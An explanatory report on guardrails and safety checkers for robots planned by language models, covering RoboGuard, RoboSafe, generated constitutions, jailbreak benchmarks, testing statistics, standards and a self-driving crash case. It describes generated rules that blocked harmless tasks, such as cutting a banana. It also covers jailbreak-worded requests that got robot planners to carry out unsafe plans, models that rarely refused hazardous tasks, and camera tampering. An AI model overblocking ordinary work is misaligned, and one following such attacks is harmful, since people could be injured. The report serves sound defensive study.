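A good fallback is one that the robot can reach from any point in the action and that stays safe until help arrives. It should also depend on as few facts as possible, and on none that are in doubt. Putting the cup on the nearest clear table requires the camera, which may be the sensor that has just failed. The robot can find a tray fixed to its own body without the camera, because the tray is always in the same place. The robot should confirm that it has such a fallback before it picks up the cup, because it may be too late to look for one once a check has failed.

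Once the robot is in a safe state, it can ask for help. The resident knows whether she is dressed, and she can decide how much privacy to give up for a quicker response. Her answer may also be wrong, but probably for different reasons than the camera's. The robot can use the minimal conflict set to ask a useful question instead of reporting an error, such as "I can see a cup in my hand, but my gripper feels empty. Am I holding it?" If she doesn't answer, the robot stays in the fallback state and calls a carer.

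## Checking plans made by language models

Many newer robots use a language model as their planner. When a resident says "find me somewhere to sit", the model turns the request into a list of commands, such as "go to the lounge" and "inspect the armchair". Rachman and colleagues report that general-purpose models have become very good at running robots.

Plans written by a language model are harder to check because engineers can't list every plan the model might write or every object it might mention. The rules are also often written as sentences such as "do not harm anyone", and no sensor measures harm. Testing a plan against such a rule requires first working out what the rule forbids, given the room and the people and objects in it.

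Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training alone isn't enough to keep a robot safe. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled real robot arms and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. A robot that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the task, so the count measures willingness more than harm. Still, so few refusals are a good reason to put the safety check outside the planner.

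### RoboGuard, step by step

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a checker of this kind called RoboGuard, and a journal accepted the paper in February 2026. Their robot is a small wheeled vehicle that explores buildings and their grounds. The designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's commands and three rules: respect people's privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The rest happens while the robot works:

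1. Mapping software maintains a map of *regions*, which are places the robot can drive to, and *objects*, which include people. Links show which regions connect and which region gives access to each object.
2. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives the rules, the commands and the current map. It takes the rules one at a time, reasons in writing about what each one means here, and writes formulas in temporal logic.
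3. A program joins all the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, much like the monitor for the stop line.
4. The program feeds the planner's commands to the automaton in order. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. If not, the program returns the safety formulas in place of the plan.

The second model never receives the user's request, so a user can't prompt it to write a lenient formula. In the last step, the published algorithm keeps the whole plan or none of it, although the paper describes this step as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows. If one command in a list of ten is forbidden, the algorithm also discards the other nine.

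These are some of the formulas from one of the paper's examples, put into words:

| Rule | On the map | Generated formula |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm anyone | a person in region 21 | never go to region 21 |
| Do not harm anyone | a hammer | never inspect the hammer |
| Do not harm anyone | a doorway | always, after a command to go to the doorway, eventually give a different command |
| Respect privacy | three people | never inspect any of them |

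The doorway formula shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The model's written reason is that the robot must not block an exit and should leave immediately, but the formula sets no deadline. Read literally, it also permits a plan in which the robot drives to the doorway and answers the user's question while still blocking the exit, because answering is a different command.

### How many unsafe plans got through

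The team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful tasks, which ranged from entering a hazardous area to injuring someone, and tested each version in three kinds of simulated surroundings. That gave 210 trials for each way of wording the request.

| Requests | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Worded to get past the planner's refusals | **92.3%** | **2.3%** |
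| Worded by an adversary who could see the map and the formulas | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner's own refusals worked when people openly asked for something unsafe, but almost never when people tried to bypass the refusals. RoboGuard stopped most unsafe plans in both cases. Even the best-informed adversary succeeded in only about 11 of 210 attempts, although an adversary who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

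The written reasoning in step 2 helped RoboGuard let through far fewer unsafe plans. In the office-building trials, it let through 4.3% of them, compared with 12.8% when the team made the model write formulas without reasoning first. Adding randomness to the model's choice of words made no difference when the model reasoned first, but raised the failure rate to 25.7% when it didn't.

On the real robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 adversarial requests, each of which had succeeded without it. This is encouraging, but with only 35 requests tested, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

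RoboGuard also left safe tasks unaffected, with 100% completed in every test. But the safe tasks in the main tests included finding a seat, counting chairs and inspecting a plant, and none required the robot to approach a person, which the formulas in the example would have forbidden. The same formulas would prevent a care robot from handing a resident a cup of tea.

A designer can avoid this by choosing different rules. In an extra experiment, Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the three rules for an imagined disaster-response robot with "do not obstruct first responders" and "avoid hazardous areas". The robot could then approach and assess injured people, and it completed all its safe tasks. One unsafe plan got through, a rate of 2.5%. However, this robot no longer has any general rule against harming people.

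### What the theorem guarantees

The paper includes a theorem that the module in steps 3 and 4 always provides a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. This sounds stronger than the test results, but "safe" here means only that the plan satisfies the formulas from step 2.

The theorem is still useful because it means that no wording from the planner can get a forbidden command past the automaton, so anyone investigating a failure can go straight to the formulas. According to the paper, failures occur when the second model doesn't produce the right formulas. Sometimes it missed a subtle meaning, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool, and sometimes the rule needed a complicated formula about time.

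A formula can also look correct but rule out nothing. In the same printed example, the rule about hazards produces "never go to construction_1", while the place appears elsewhere as "construction_area_1". This may be only a misprint, and another formula in the example banned the area anyway because somebody was standing in it. But if a formula forbids going to a place that isn't on the map, every plan satisfies it, so the robot could drive into the building site and the theorem would still hold.

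Engineers can catch some of these errors with very little work. A short program can compare every name in the formulas with the map, and a solver can test whether the formulas contradict one another, which would leave the robot with no permitted plan. Neither test would detect that a hammer is missing from the list of weapons.

### When the person isn't on the map yet

In one trial on the real robot, the team told it to find a person and collide with them. Nobody was on the map at the start, so RoboGuard generated no formula to protect anyone. The planner proposed exploring, which broke no rule, and RoboGuard allowed it. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard generated a formula that banned going to the person's region, and the next plan failed the check.

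The trial ended well, and Ravichandran and colleagues present it as evidence that RoboGuard adapts to new information. It also shows that the closed-world assumption can affect the rules themselves. Normally, when a fact is missing, the rule still exists but one of its conditions is unknown. Here the rule about that person doesn't exist until the detector finds them, so until then even a cautious check would have no rule about them to test.

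The check may also be too slow to prevent a collision. Testing a short plan is almost instant, but the second model must first write the formulas, which uses about 4,300 tokens (units of text) per check. If that takes three seconds and the robot moves at one metre per second, the robot would reach someone who steps out from behind a shelf two metres ahead before the model had written a formula about them. The robot therefore still needs an ordinary collision sensor that stops it for any object in its way, whether or not the object is on the map.

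A designer could close part of the gap with a rule that doesn't mention anyone in particular, such as "move slowly in any region you haven't fully seen". The authors list the need for an accurate map as a limitation and say perception needs its own safeguards.

### Rules in the form of short programs

*RoboSafe* (December 2025) describes a checker for household robots that writes a new test for each action. Its main example is a command to turn on the microwave, which is harmless with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and properties such as whether they are sharp. The software retrieves the three most similar cases from its memory of earlier ones, and the model uses them to write an explanation and a Python condition. An ordinary Python interpreter evaluates the condition and blocks the action if it signals a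 danger.

Some dangers develop over several steps, like a stove that nobody turns off. At the start of each task, the model therefore derives requirements of three kinds from the instruction:

- One action has to come before another, such as taking the fork out before turning on the microwave.
- One action has to follow another within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove.
- One action has to follow another immediately.

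If the robot is about to break a requirement, the checker inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. The checker measures time limits in steps rather than seconds, so a robot that spends ten minutes on one step could leave the stove on that whole time.

People can instead write the conditions in advance. AgentSpec does this with a small formal language for rules about an agent's actions. Ravichandran and colleagues count the "safety chip", an earlier design from 2024, among these methods, and argue that they don't suit open-ended settings because somebody has to list the specifications by hand.

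*RoboSafe* compares its method with AgentSpec and with ThinkSafe, in which a model simply judges whether each action is harmful. The tests used three planners built on GPT-4o in a simulated home. These are averages over the three:

| Checker | Hazardous instructions carried out | Long tasks completed safely | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 8.0% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 6.0% | 91.2% |
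| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 4.0% | **24.1%** |
| RoboSafe | **4.8%** | **32.0%** | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe was nearly as good as RoboSafe at stopping hazards, but it blocked so many harmless actions that the robot was close to useless. AgentSpec's rules rarely blocked harmless actions, but they missed most of the hazards. RoboSafe did well on both counts, although a robot handling 30 ordinary requests a day would fail about two more than it would with no checker. Two-thirds of the long tasks still didn't end in a safe, completed plan.

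The comparison probably favors RoboSafe somewhat. RoboSafe's developers ran the tests of AgentSpec, and handwritten rules are only as good as the effort put into them. RoboSafe's memory also started with eight examples from the training portion of the same benchmark, so its first cases resembled the test. The paper reports that an action took 0.15 seconds with RoboSafe and 0.13 without. That difference is too small to include a call to a large model, so it presumably leaves out the time to write the condition.

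Two features of the design would worry an engineer more than the timing. The same model describes the scene and writes the condition, so if it overlooks the fork, the condition won't mention forks either. RoboSafe also adds new conditions to its memory as it works, as long as their code runs without errors. A wrong condition can pass that test, and the software may then retrieve it as an example for later ones.

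### Constitutions generated from images

A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in plain language that developers place in a model's instructions. The model then judges whether a proposed action violates the list, without translating anything into logic. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) produced such rules automatically from ordinary pictures taken by robots and people in homes and offices. One model suggested something dangerous to add to a picture, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule from the chainsaw scene was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

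The team combined thousands of such rules into shorter lists and used a model to amend them. The model describes a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, then rewrites the rule to allow for it. For example, a ban on injuring people could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of scenes and instructions partly based on hospital injury reports, to test the results. The score is the share of instructions on which the model's verdict agrees with people's. To simulate a model that somebody has tampered with, they also ran every test with instructions telling the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

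| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal model | Agreement, reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | **88.8%** | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | **80.9%** |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% averages the two scores in the last row. With a normal model, the huge generated constitution did slightly worse than a two-line text about being a good person. It did better than the short text when the model's own values were unreliable, because a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves little to interpret. The scores with no constitution aren't quite comparable, since the model then had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable instead of whether it broke a rule.

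Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Some of the rules were also strange in practice. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Another generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, though Sermanet and colleagues point out that this might suit some healthcare settings. They recommend that people review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it. But reviewing 298,000 characters means reading roughly 50,000 words, and they leave detecting conflicts between rules to future work. The solvers that find conflicts in SLEEC rules can't check these rules until somebody translates them into formulas.

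### Later versions of the benchmark

The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark tests whether a model can apply a stated rule to what it sees. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. The leading models of September 2025 broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time, but did worse with videos, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Stating a rule in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for checking the model's plan against it, at least with models of that generation. Current models are much stronger, and the study found that more reasoning time improved the results.

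Google DeepMind has since added two more tests. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. The test measures whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it's unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed on 10 November and measures resistance to manipulated instructions. Google reported a score of 99.5% for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

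The 22 refusals in 300 RoboHarm trials don't necessarily contradict that, because the tests involved different models and different tasks, and RoboHarm counted only explicit refusals. Google DeepMind also doesn't rely on refusals alone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

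### Fixed rules or generated ones

Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many situations a guardrail covers and how strongly it enforces its limits. RoboGuard tries to achieve both broad coverage and strong enforcement by using a language model for the first and an automaton for the second. The weak point is then the translation between them.

People can approve a fixed rule before the robot starts work, but a generated rule may exist for only a few seconds, and nobody reads it unless something goes wrong. A generated rule can also miss the same dangers as the planner. In the RoboGuard tests, the planner and the rule-writing model were both GPT-4o, so if one didn't recognise an object as dangerous, the other might well have missed it too. But fixed rules miss dangers that nobody listed, as AgentSpec's results show, and people won't think of every object that is unsafe to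 microwave.

Much of what RoboGuard generates doesn't need a language model. Rules like "never go to region 21" and "never go to region 35" are instances of one general rule, "never go to a region with a person in it". An engineer could write that rule once, see straight away that it's too strict for a care robot, and change it to "approach people only slowly and only when they have asked". An ordinary program could then apply it to every person on the map. The language model would be needed only for questions the fixed rules leave open, such as whether a particular hammer is a weapon.

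If the program joins the generated formulas to the fixed ones with "and", adding them can only rule out plans. A bad generated formula can then stop the robot from doing something useful, but it can't permit anything that a fixed rule forbids. This protection is weaker when the fixed rules include duties. For example, a generated ban on approaching people would stop the robot from checking on a resident who has fallen. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the ban or the duty takes priority, as with any other conflicting rules.

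Generated formulas are also worth keeping. RoboGuard's second model writes a reason next to each one, so a carer or engineer could review a week's formulas, delete unhelpful ones such as the rule about door handles, and add the sensible ones to the fixed list after checking for conflicts.

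## Measuring whether the checker works

A checker that rejects every plan never lets a violation through, and one that approves every plan never gets in the robot's way. Engineers therefore can't judge a checker by the unsafe plans it stops alone. They need four measurements:

- *Missed violations*: how often the checker passes an action that breaks a rule.
- *False alarms*: how often it blocks an action that breaks none.
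- *Time to verdict*, compared with the time the robot has left to act.
- *Deadlock*: the share of time in which no action passes and the robot has only its fallback.

For the first two, testers have to judge "breaks a rule" by the actual state of the room. If they compare the verdicts with the robot's own stored facts, a checker with a correct solver will get a perfect score even if the camera is always wrong. The true facts have to come from another source, such as a simulator or a person who labels the recordings.

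### False alarms by the hour

Suppose a checker runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, which makes it right 99.99% of the time when nothing is wrong. It runs 36,000 checks an hour, so the robot still stops needlessly 3.6 times an hour on average, or about once every 17 minutes.

This assumes that the errors are independent, but a camera's mistakes tend to recur from one image to the next. If each mistake lasts five seconds, it produces 50 false alarms in a row, and the same error rate means one interruption every 14 hours. Testers should therefore count episodes of error as well as individual errors.

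Missed violations, by contrast, do more harm when they are clustered. If the checker misses a violation once and catches it a tenth of a second later, the robot may hardly have moved, but by the time it has missed the same violation 50 times in a row, the robot has opened the curtains.

An engineer might make the robot wait for two failed checks in a row before it stops. This would cut false alarms to about one every 2,800 hours if errors were independent. If each error lasted five seconds, waiting would barely reduce false alarms and would still delay the robot's response to real violations by a tenth of a second.

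False alarms are also a safety problem when the robot responds by calling somebody. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, warn that robots can overwhelm people by deferring to them too readily. A carer responsible for ten robots, each making 3.6 calls an hour, would get a call every 100 seconds and might well start to approve requests without looking.

### Late verdicts and deadlocks

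Suppose a glass is 0.6 metres from the edge of a table and rolling towards it at 0.4 metres per second. It will fall in 1.5 seconds. If the arm needs 0.9 seconds to reach the glass, that leaves a total of 0.6 seconds for the camera, the classifier and the checker.

Average check time is a poor guide to whether verdicts will arrive in time. A checker that normally takes 50 milliseconds but needs two seconds in one check out of 10,000 still averages about 50 milliseconds. At ten checks a second, that delay would occur several times an hour. Testers should report the slowest checks and count a verdict that arrives too late as a missed violation. Putting a time limit on the solver would turn some of the late verdicts into false alarms, because a cautious checker treats a timeout as a failure.

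An average can also hide deadlock. A robot with no permitted action for 1% of the day is stuck for about 14 minutes. That hardly matters if the minutes are scattered through the night, but it's a serious problem if they all come after a fall in the bathroom.

### Three million quiet hours

Missed violations should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. Let *p* be the probability of a failure in any one hour. If the hours are independent, the probability of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

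*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as three failures per 1,000 hours. The same formula works for test cases. De Sanctis and colleagues' system passed all 750 of its tests, so its error rate on cases drawn the same way could still be as high as about 0.4%.

To show that failures happen less than once in a million hours, a team needs about three million hours of operation without a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years and 1,000 robots would take 125 days. If one failure occurs in *n* hours, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n* per hour, so the team needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

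The target is realistic for machinery. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades them by performance level, and level d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. Engineers calculate such rates from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and circuits, and from how those parts back each other up, rather than waiting for failures to happen. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a camera will misidentify skin as a jumper in an unfamiliar home.

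The hours also have to be independent and typical of later use. A thousand robots in a thousand copies of the same model flat mostly repeat one test. A software update may make the earlier hours irrelevant, since they were spent testing a different program. Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues similarly argue that exposing self-driving cars to vast amounts of real traffic is prohibitively expensive and a poor way to catch the rare cases that matter most.

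### Feeding the checker false facts

*Fault injection* avoids the wait by causing the errors on purpose. The tester starts with a situation whose true facts are known, corrupts one of the facts on its way to the checker, and records what the robot does. In these examples the resident is undressed, is not highly distressed and has asked for open curtains:

| Injected fault | Likely result |
|---|---|
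| "undressed" changes from true to unknown | the cautious check refuses to open the curtains |
| the camera places her in the kitchen, the smartwatch in the bedroom | the checker finds a contradiction and the robot looks again |
| "undressed" keeps its value from ten minutes ago, when she was dressed | **the curtains open**, unless old facts expire |
| "undressed" changes from true to false | **the curtains open**, unless another fact contradicts it |

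With 30 facts and three kinds of fault (reversed, unknown and out of date), there are 90 single faults and 3,915 pairs. A program that runs ten tests a second can test all the pairs in under seven minutes. Testing pairs is useful because one broken part, such as a controller shared by two sensors, can corrupt several facts at once.

The result is the share of faults of each kind that lead to a violation. To estimate how often violations will happen in service, the tester multiplies this share by how often perception makes that mistake. The invented detector used earlier to set a threshold wrongly reported "dressed" for 10 undressed residents in every 1,000 requests. If fault injection shows that the checker can use other facts to catch four in ten of these errors, six violations per 1,000 requests remain. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the injected errors match the real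 ones. For example, steam in a bathroom might blind the camera and disrupt a second sensor, and a test that corrupts one fact at a time would miss this.

### Searching for a scene that breaks a rule

Random testing mostly covers harmless scenes. *Falsification* automatically searches for a scene in which the system breaks a rule. The program simulates a scene, calculates the robustness margin, changes the scene and tries again, favouring changes that lower the margin. For a rule about keeping a distance from people, the program might make a person walk faster or start behind a door. It stops when the margin falls below zero.

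*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's competition between eight such tools. One task is to find throttle and brake inputs that make a simulated car reach a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. Another is to find a starting position from which an F-16's collision-avoidance system lets the aircraft hit the ground. One tool, ARIsTEO, is made for simulations that take hours. It searches a fast approximation first, then tests any failure on the original. Another, ATheNA, lets an engineer add hints, which for the car mean pressing the throttle and leaving the brake alone. The organisers checked that the submitted inputs broke the rules.

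The method works better for distances and speeds than for the facts in the curtains rule. "Undressed" is either true or false, so a small change to the scene usually doesn't change the margin, which leaves the search without guidance. A tester could instead use the classifier's score and look for lighting and clothing that push an undressed resident's score towards "dressed".

For ranked rules, ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* explains how to connect a driving system to a simulator, define the rulebook it should satisfy, and search for scenes in which it fails.

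A counterexample proves that a failure is possible, but finding none is only weak evidence that the robot is safe. The share of searches that find a counterexample doesn't measure how often the robot would fail in normal use, because the program deliberately looks for bad scenes.

### Tests for robots that accept any instruction

A falsification tool needs a rule to break and a set of scenes to search. For a robot that takes spoken requests, both depend on the request. In *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) generate the rule and the scenes automatically.

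The program first describes the world in *situation calculus*, a logic in which each state results from a sequence of actions. Every action has conditions and effects. For example, the robot can turn on a microwave only if the door is closed, everything inside can safely be heated and at least one thing needs heating. The program also derives indirect facts. If a plate is in the microwave, for instance, it concludes that the bread on the plate is in there too.

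A grammar then generates tasks, and the program works backwards through each one to find the starting states that make it possible. "Open the microwave, then close it" requires a closed microwave that isn't running. "Open the microwave, then open it again" is impossible from any start, so the program discards it. Most longer tasks fail this test:

| Grammar steps allowed | Grammatical tasks | Possible tasks | Pairs of starting state and task | Enough for two-way coverage |
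|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 583 | 277 | 523 | 171 |
| 10 | **4,279** | **345** | 773 | 224 |

Two-way coverage means that every allowed pair of choices, such as "the bread starts on the plate" and "the robot moves the plate", appears in at least one test. It reduces the number of tests on the assumption that most faults depend on only a few choices at once.

The second stage turns each pair into a simulated scene and a formula in signal temporal logic. A door counts as open when its angle exceeds 80 degrees, and one object counts as on another when their surfaces are within a centimetre. The formula requires the right state to follow each action within a time limit. It covers every listed fact, including those the task should not change, so a robot that opens the microwave but knocks the bread off its plate fails.

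Li and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's 2025 controller for humanoid robots, on the 25 simplest pairs. The search found a failure in 22 of them on its first attempt. In one, the robot failed to pick up an apple it had to put in a drawer, and in another it couldn't open a microwave. These were failures to finish a job, not harm to anyone. Because the controller is so weak, the experiment gives little idea of how well the search would find rare faults in a good one.

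The monitor in this framework reads every fact from the simulator, so it tests the robot's controller and not a checker that relies on cameras. A tester could adapt the framework by replacing the task formula with a behaviour rule and running two monitors side by side, one using the simulator's facts and the other using what the robot perceives. The checker has missed a violation if only the first monitor reports it, and has raised a false alarm if only the second does.

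Sinha and colleagues expect most of the evidence for general-purpose robots to come from such offline tests, because testing for danger in the real world is dangerous. They think the main difficulty is making the results trustworthy, which includes narrowing the gap between simulation and reality and combining many imperfect simulated tests with a few real ones in a statistically sound way. They also want tests to continue after the robot enters service and to grade failures by severity, since an average that counts a dropped sock and a scalded hand equally is of little use.

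### Separating the three claims

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robot won't open the curtains on an undressed resident. The claim depends on three others, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could be wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | conflict searches and review by the people affected | the formula isn't what they meant |
| The facts are right | error rates measured in homes like this one | the new home is different |
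| The inference is right | proofs, certificates and comparison with a second solver | a bug in the program that links the solver to the motors |

Measuring errors in facts, rules and inference separately prevents strong evidence for one from hiding weak evidence for another. Suppose that in a million decisions, false facts cause 2,000 violations, wrong rules cause 100 and faulty inference causes one. A perfect solver would reduce the total from 2,101 to 2,100. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise mathematically proven reasoning even though residents wouldn't notice any improvement.

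Human review is limited evidence that the rules are correct. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people could not use formal specifications to validate even simple robot behaviour, however the researchers presented the specifications. Reviewers may do better with concrete examples of runs that a rule allows or forbids.

A proof about the whole robot also needs a model of its surroundings. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues point out that such a model is always incomplete, and the proof holds only while the real environment matches it. They suggest using the same model as a monitor during operation, so the robot can detect when the proof's assumptions have failed.

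The three claims are not fully independent. Physical rules help to expose false facts, so a wrong physical rule can undermine the claims about both the rules and the facts. A safety argument therefore needs tests of the complete robot as well as separate evidence for its parts.

### What standards and law ask for

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, is the closest match to this kind of argument. It requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, and does not prescribe a particular technology. ASTM F3269, written for aircraft, describes an architecture called run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex function that engineers can't fully verify and switches to a trusted recovery function when the complex one is about to leave safe limits. A robot's planner, checker and fallback fit the same pattern, but aircraft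 monitors mostly test measured quantities such as altitude, which are easier to trust than a classifier's label for clothing.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the installations around them, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both concentrate on physical hazards, such as collisions and crushing. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

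Standards are usually voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some texts still give 14 January, the date before a correction that IBF Solutions sets out. Several of its requirements would affect a robot with a checker:

- If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the machine must not start, or its moving parts must stop.
- Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding.
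- An emergency stop must act as fast as possible without creating new risks, and it can only back up other safeguards.

If a checker serves as a protective device, the robot can't treat a solver crash as permission to continue. A robot that sends its checks to a remote server also needs a safe response for when the connection drops mid-task.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". A fixed list of handwritten rules probably doesn't fit this description, but a checker such as RoboSafe seems much closer to it because it adds conditions to its memory as it works.

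The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that can affect a machine's safety. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can show that they comply by using the standards written for the AI Act.

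Few machines will qualify as high-risk at first, according to a British government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). To qualify, the AI must be a safety component, meaning that it is intended to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or that its failure could endanger health and safety. The product must also belong to a category that requires outside assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following approved standards. A check that stops a robot from handing hot tea to a sleeping person could meet the first condition, but the check that keeps the curtains closed probably wouldn't, because it protects the resident's privacy rather than her physical safety.

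## How the checks fail in open environments

A checker can establish that a robot's facts and rules fit together, but a false description of a room can fit together as well as a true one. Suppose a care robot is tidying a bedroom and needs somewhere to put a blanket. Its camera software has classified a low metal box by the wall as a bench. The box is really an electric heater, and it is on. The checker receives:

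- *Facts:* the robot is holding a blanket, the object by the wall is a bench, and nothing is on the bench.
- *Physical rules:* an object is of only one kind, and the robot can put down only what it is holding.
- *Behaviour rule:* never put cloth on a heater.
- *Planned action:* put the blanket on the bench.

The facts, physical rules and action are consistent, so the action doesn't pass vacuously. No relevant fact is undecided, so even a cautious check considers only one case, in which the robot puts a blanket on a bench. The check allows this, although the blanket may catch fire.

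A better solver wouldn't help, because a robot would store exactly the same facts in a bedroom where the object by the wall really is a bench. A checker that works only from stored facts has to give the same verdict in both rooms, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Physical rules narrow the possibilities, but they rarely leave only the true one. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations. If the rules exclude 99.9% of them, about 1,000 remain, and only one describes the room. Consistency tests are useful because a random error may well produce an excluded combination, but an attacker can choose an error that produces an allowed one. Sinha and colleagues warn that somebody could edit a warning sign out of a robot's camera images to lead it into a hazardous area. The missing sign is unlikely to violate any rule, because most places don't have one.

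### Five ways to start the same fire

In an open environment, nobody has listed all the objects, events and conditions in advance. The robot could put the blanket on the heater for several reasons, and each needs a different repair:

| What went wrong | In the bedroom | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary has no name for the object | the software can choose only "bench", "table" or "chair" | add "heater" and "none of these" |
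| A false fact fits all the others | the software can recognise heaters but mistakes this one for a bench | add independent evidence, such as a heat sensor |
| A rule is missing | the robot recognises the heater, but nobody wrote a rule about cloth | add the rule |
| A rule applies outside its intended conditions | a rule allows cloth on a heater that is switched off, but this one has a timer | limit the rule to heaters without timers |
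| A fact is out of date | the heater was off ten minutes ago, but the resident has since turned it on | look again before acting |

The plan passes the check in every row. Someone reviewing the rules and labels at a desk might spot the missing name, the missing rule or the careless condition, but the false label and the outdated fact arise only while the robot is running.

The robot's sensors also limit which facts it can use. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't smell and so can't detect spoiled milk before serving it. An engineer could write a rule against serving spoiled milk, but the robot couldn't directly tell when the rule applied.

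### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

Three cases from public roads show how such failures happen. The vehicles may not have used logical checkers, so the suggestions below about what a checker could have caught are this report's analysis, not the investigators' findings.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. It had approached at about 45 miles per hour and was still travelling at 39 when it hit her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her:

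| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
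| 1.2 | bicycle | **moves into the car's path** |

Whenever the label changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

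For most of those seconds, a check of the current facts would have found nothing wrong. An unknown object was standing still in another lane, and the car was staying in its own. Only comparing one moment with the next reveals the contradiction, because a stationary object can't be in a different place a second later. A monitor could have detected this from her positions without knowing what she was. A rule from Hekmatnejad and colleagues gives the software a second to classify an object and then requires it to keep the same class. The software would have broken that rule 4.2 seconds before impact.

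That would have left enough time to stop. The car was about 80 metres away at that point, according to the NTSB's figures. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits, or 62 if it waited a second before braking. But a failed rule would have shown only that at least one label was wrong. The car would also have needed a cautious response, such as slowing down because the object might be a person crossing the road.

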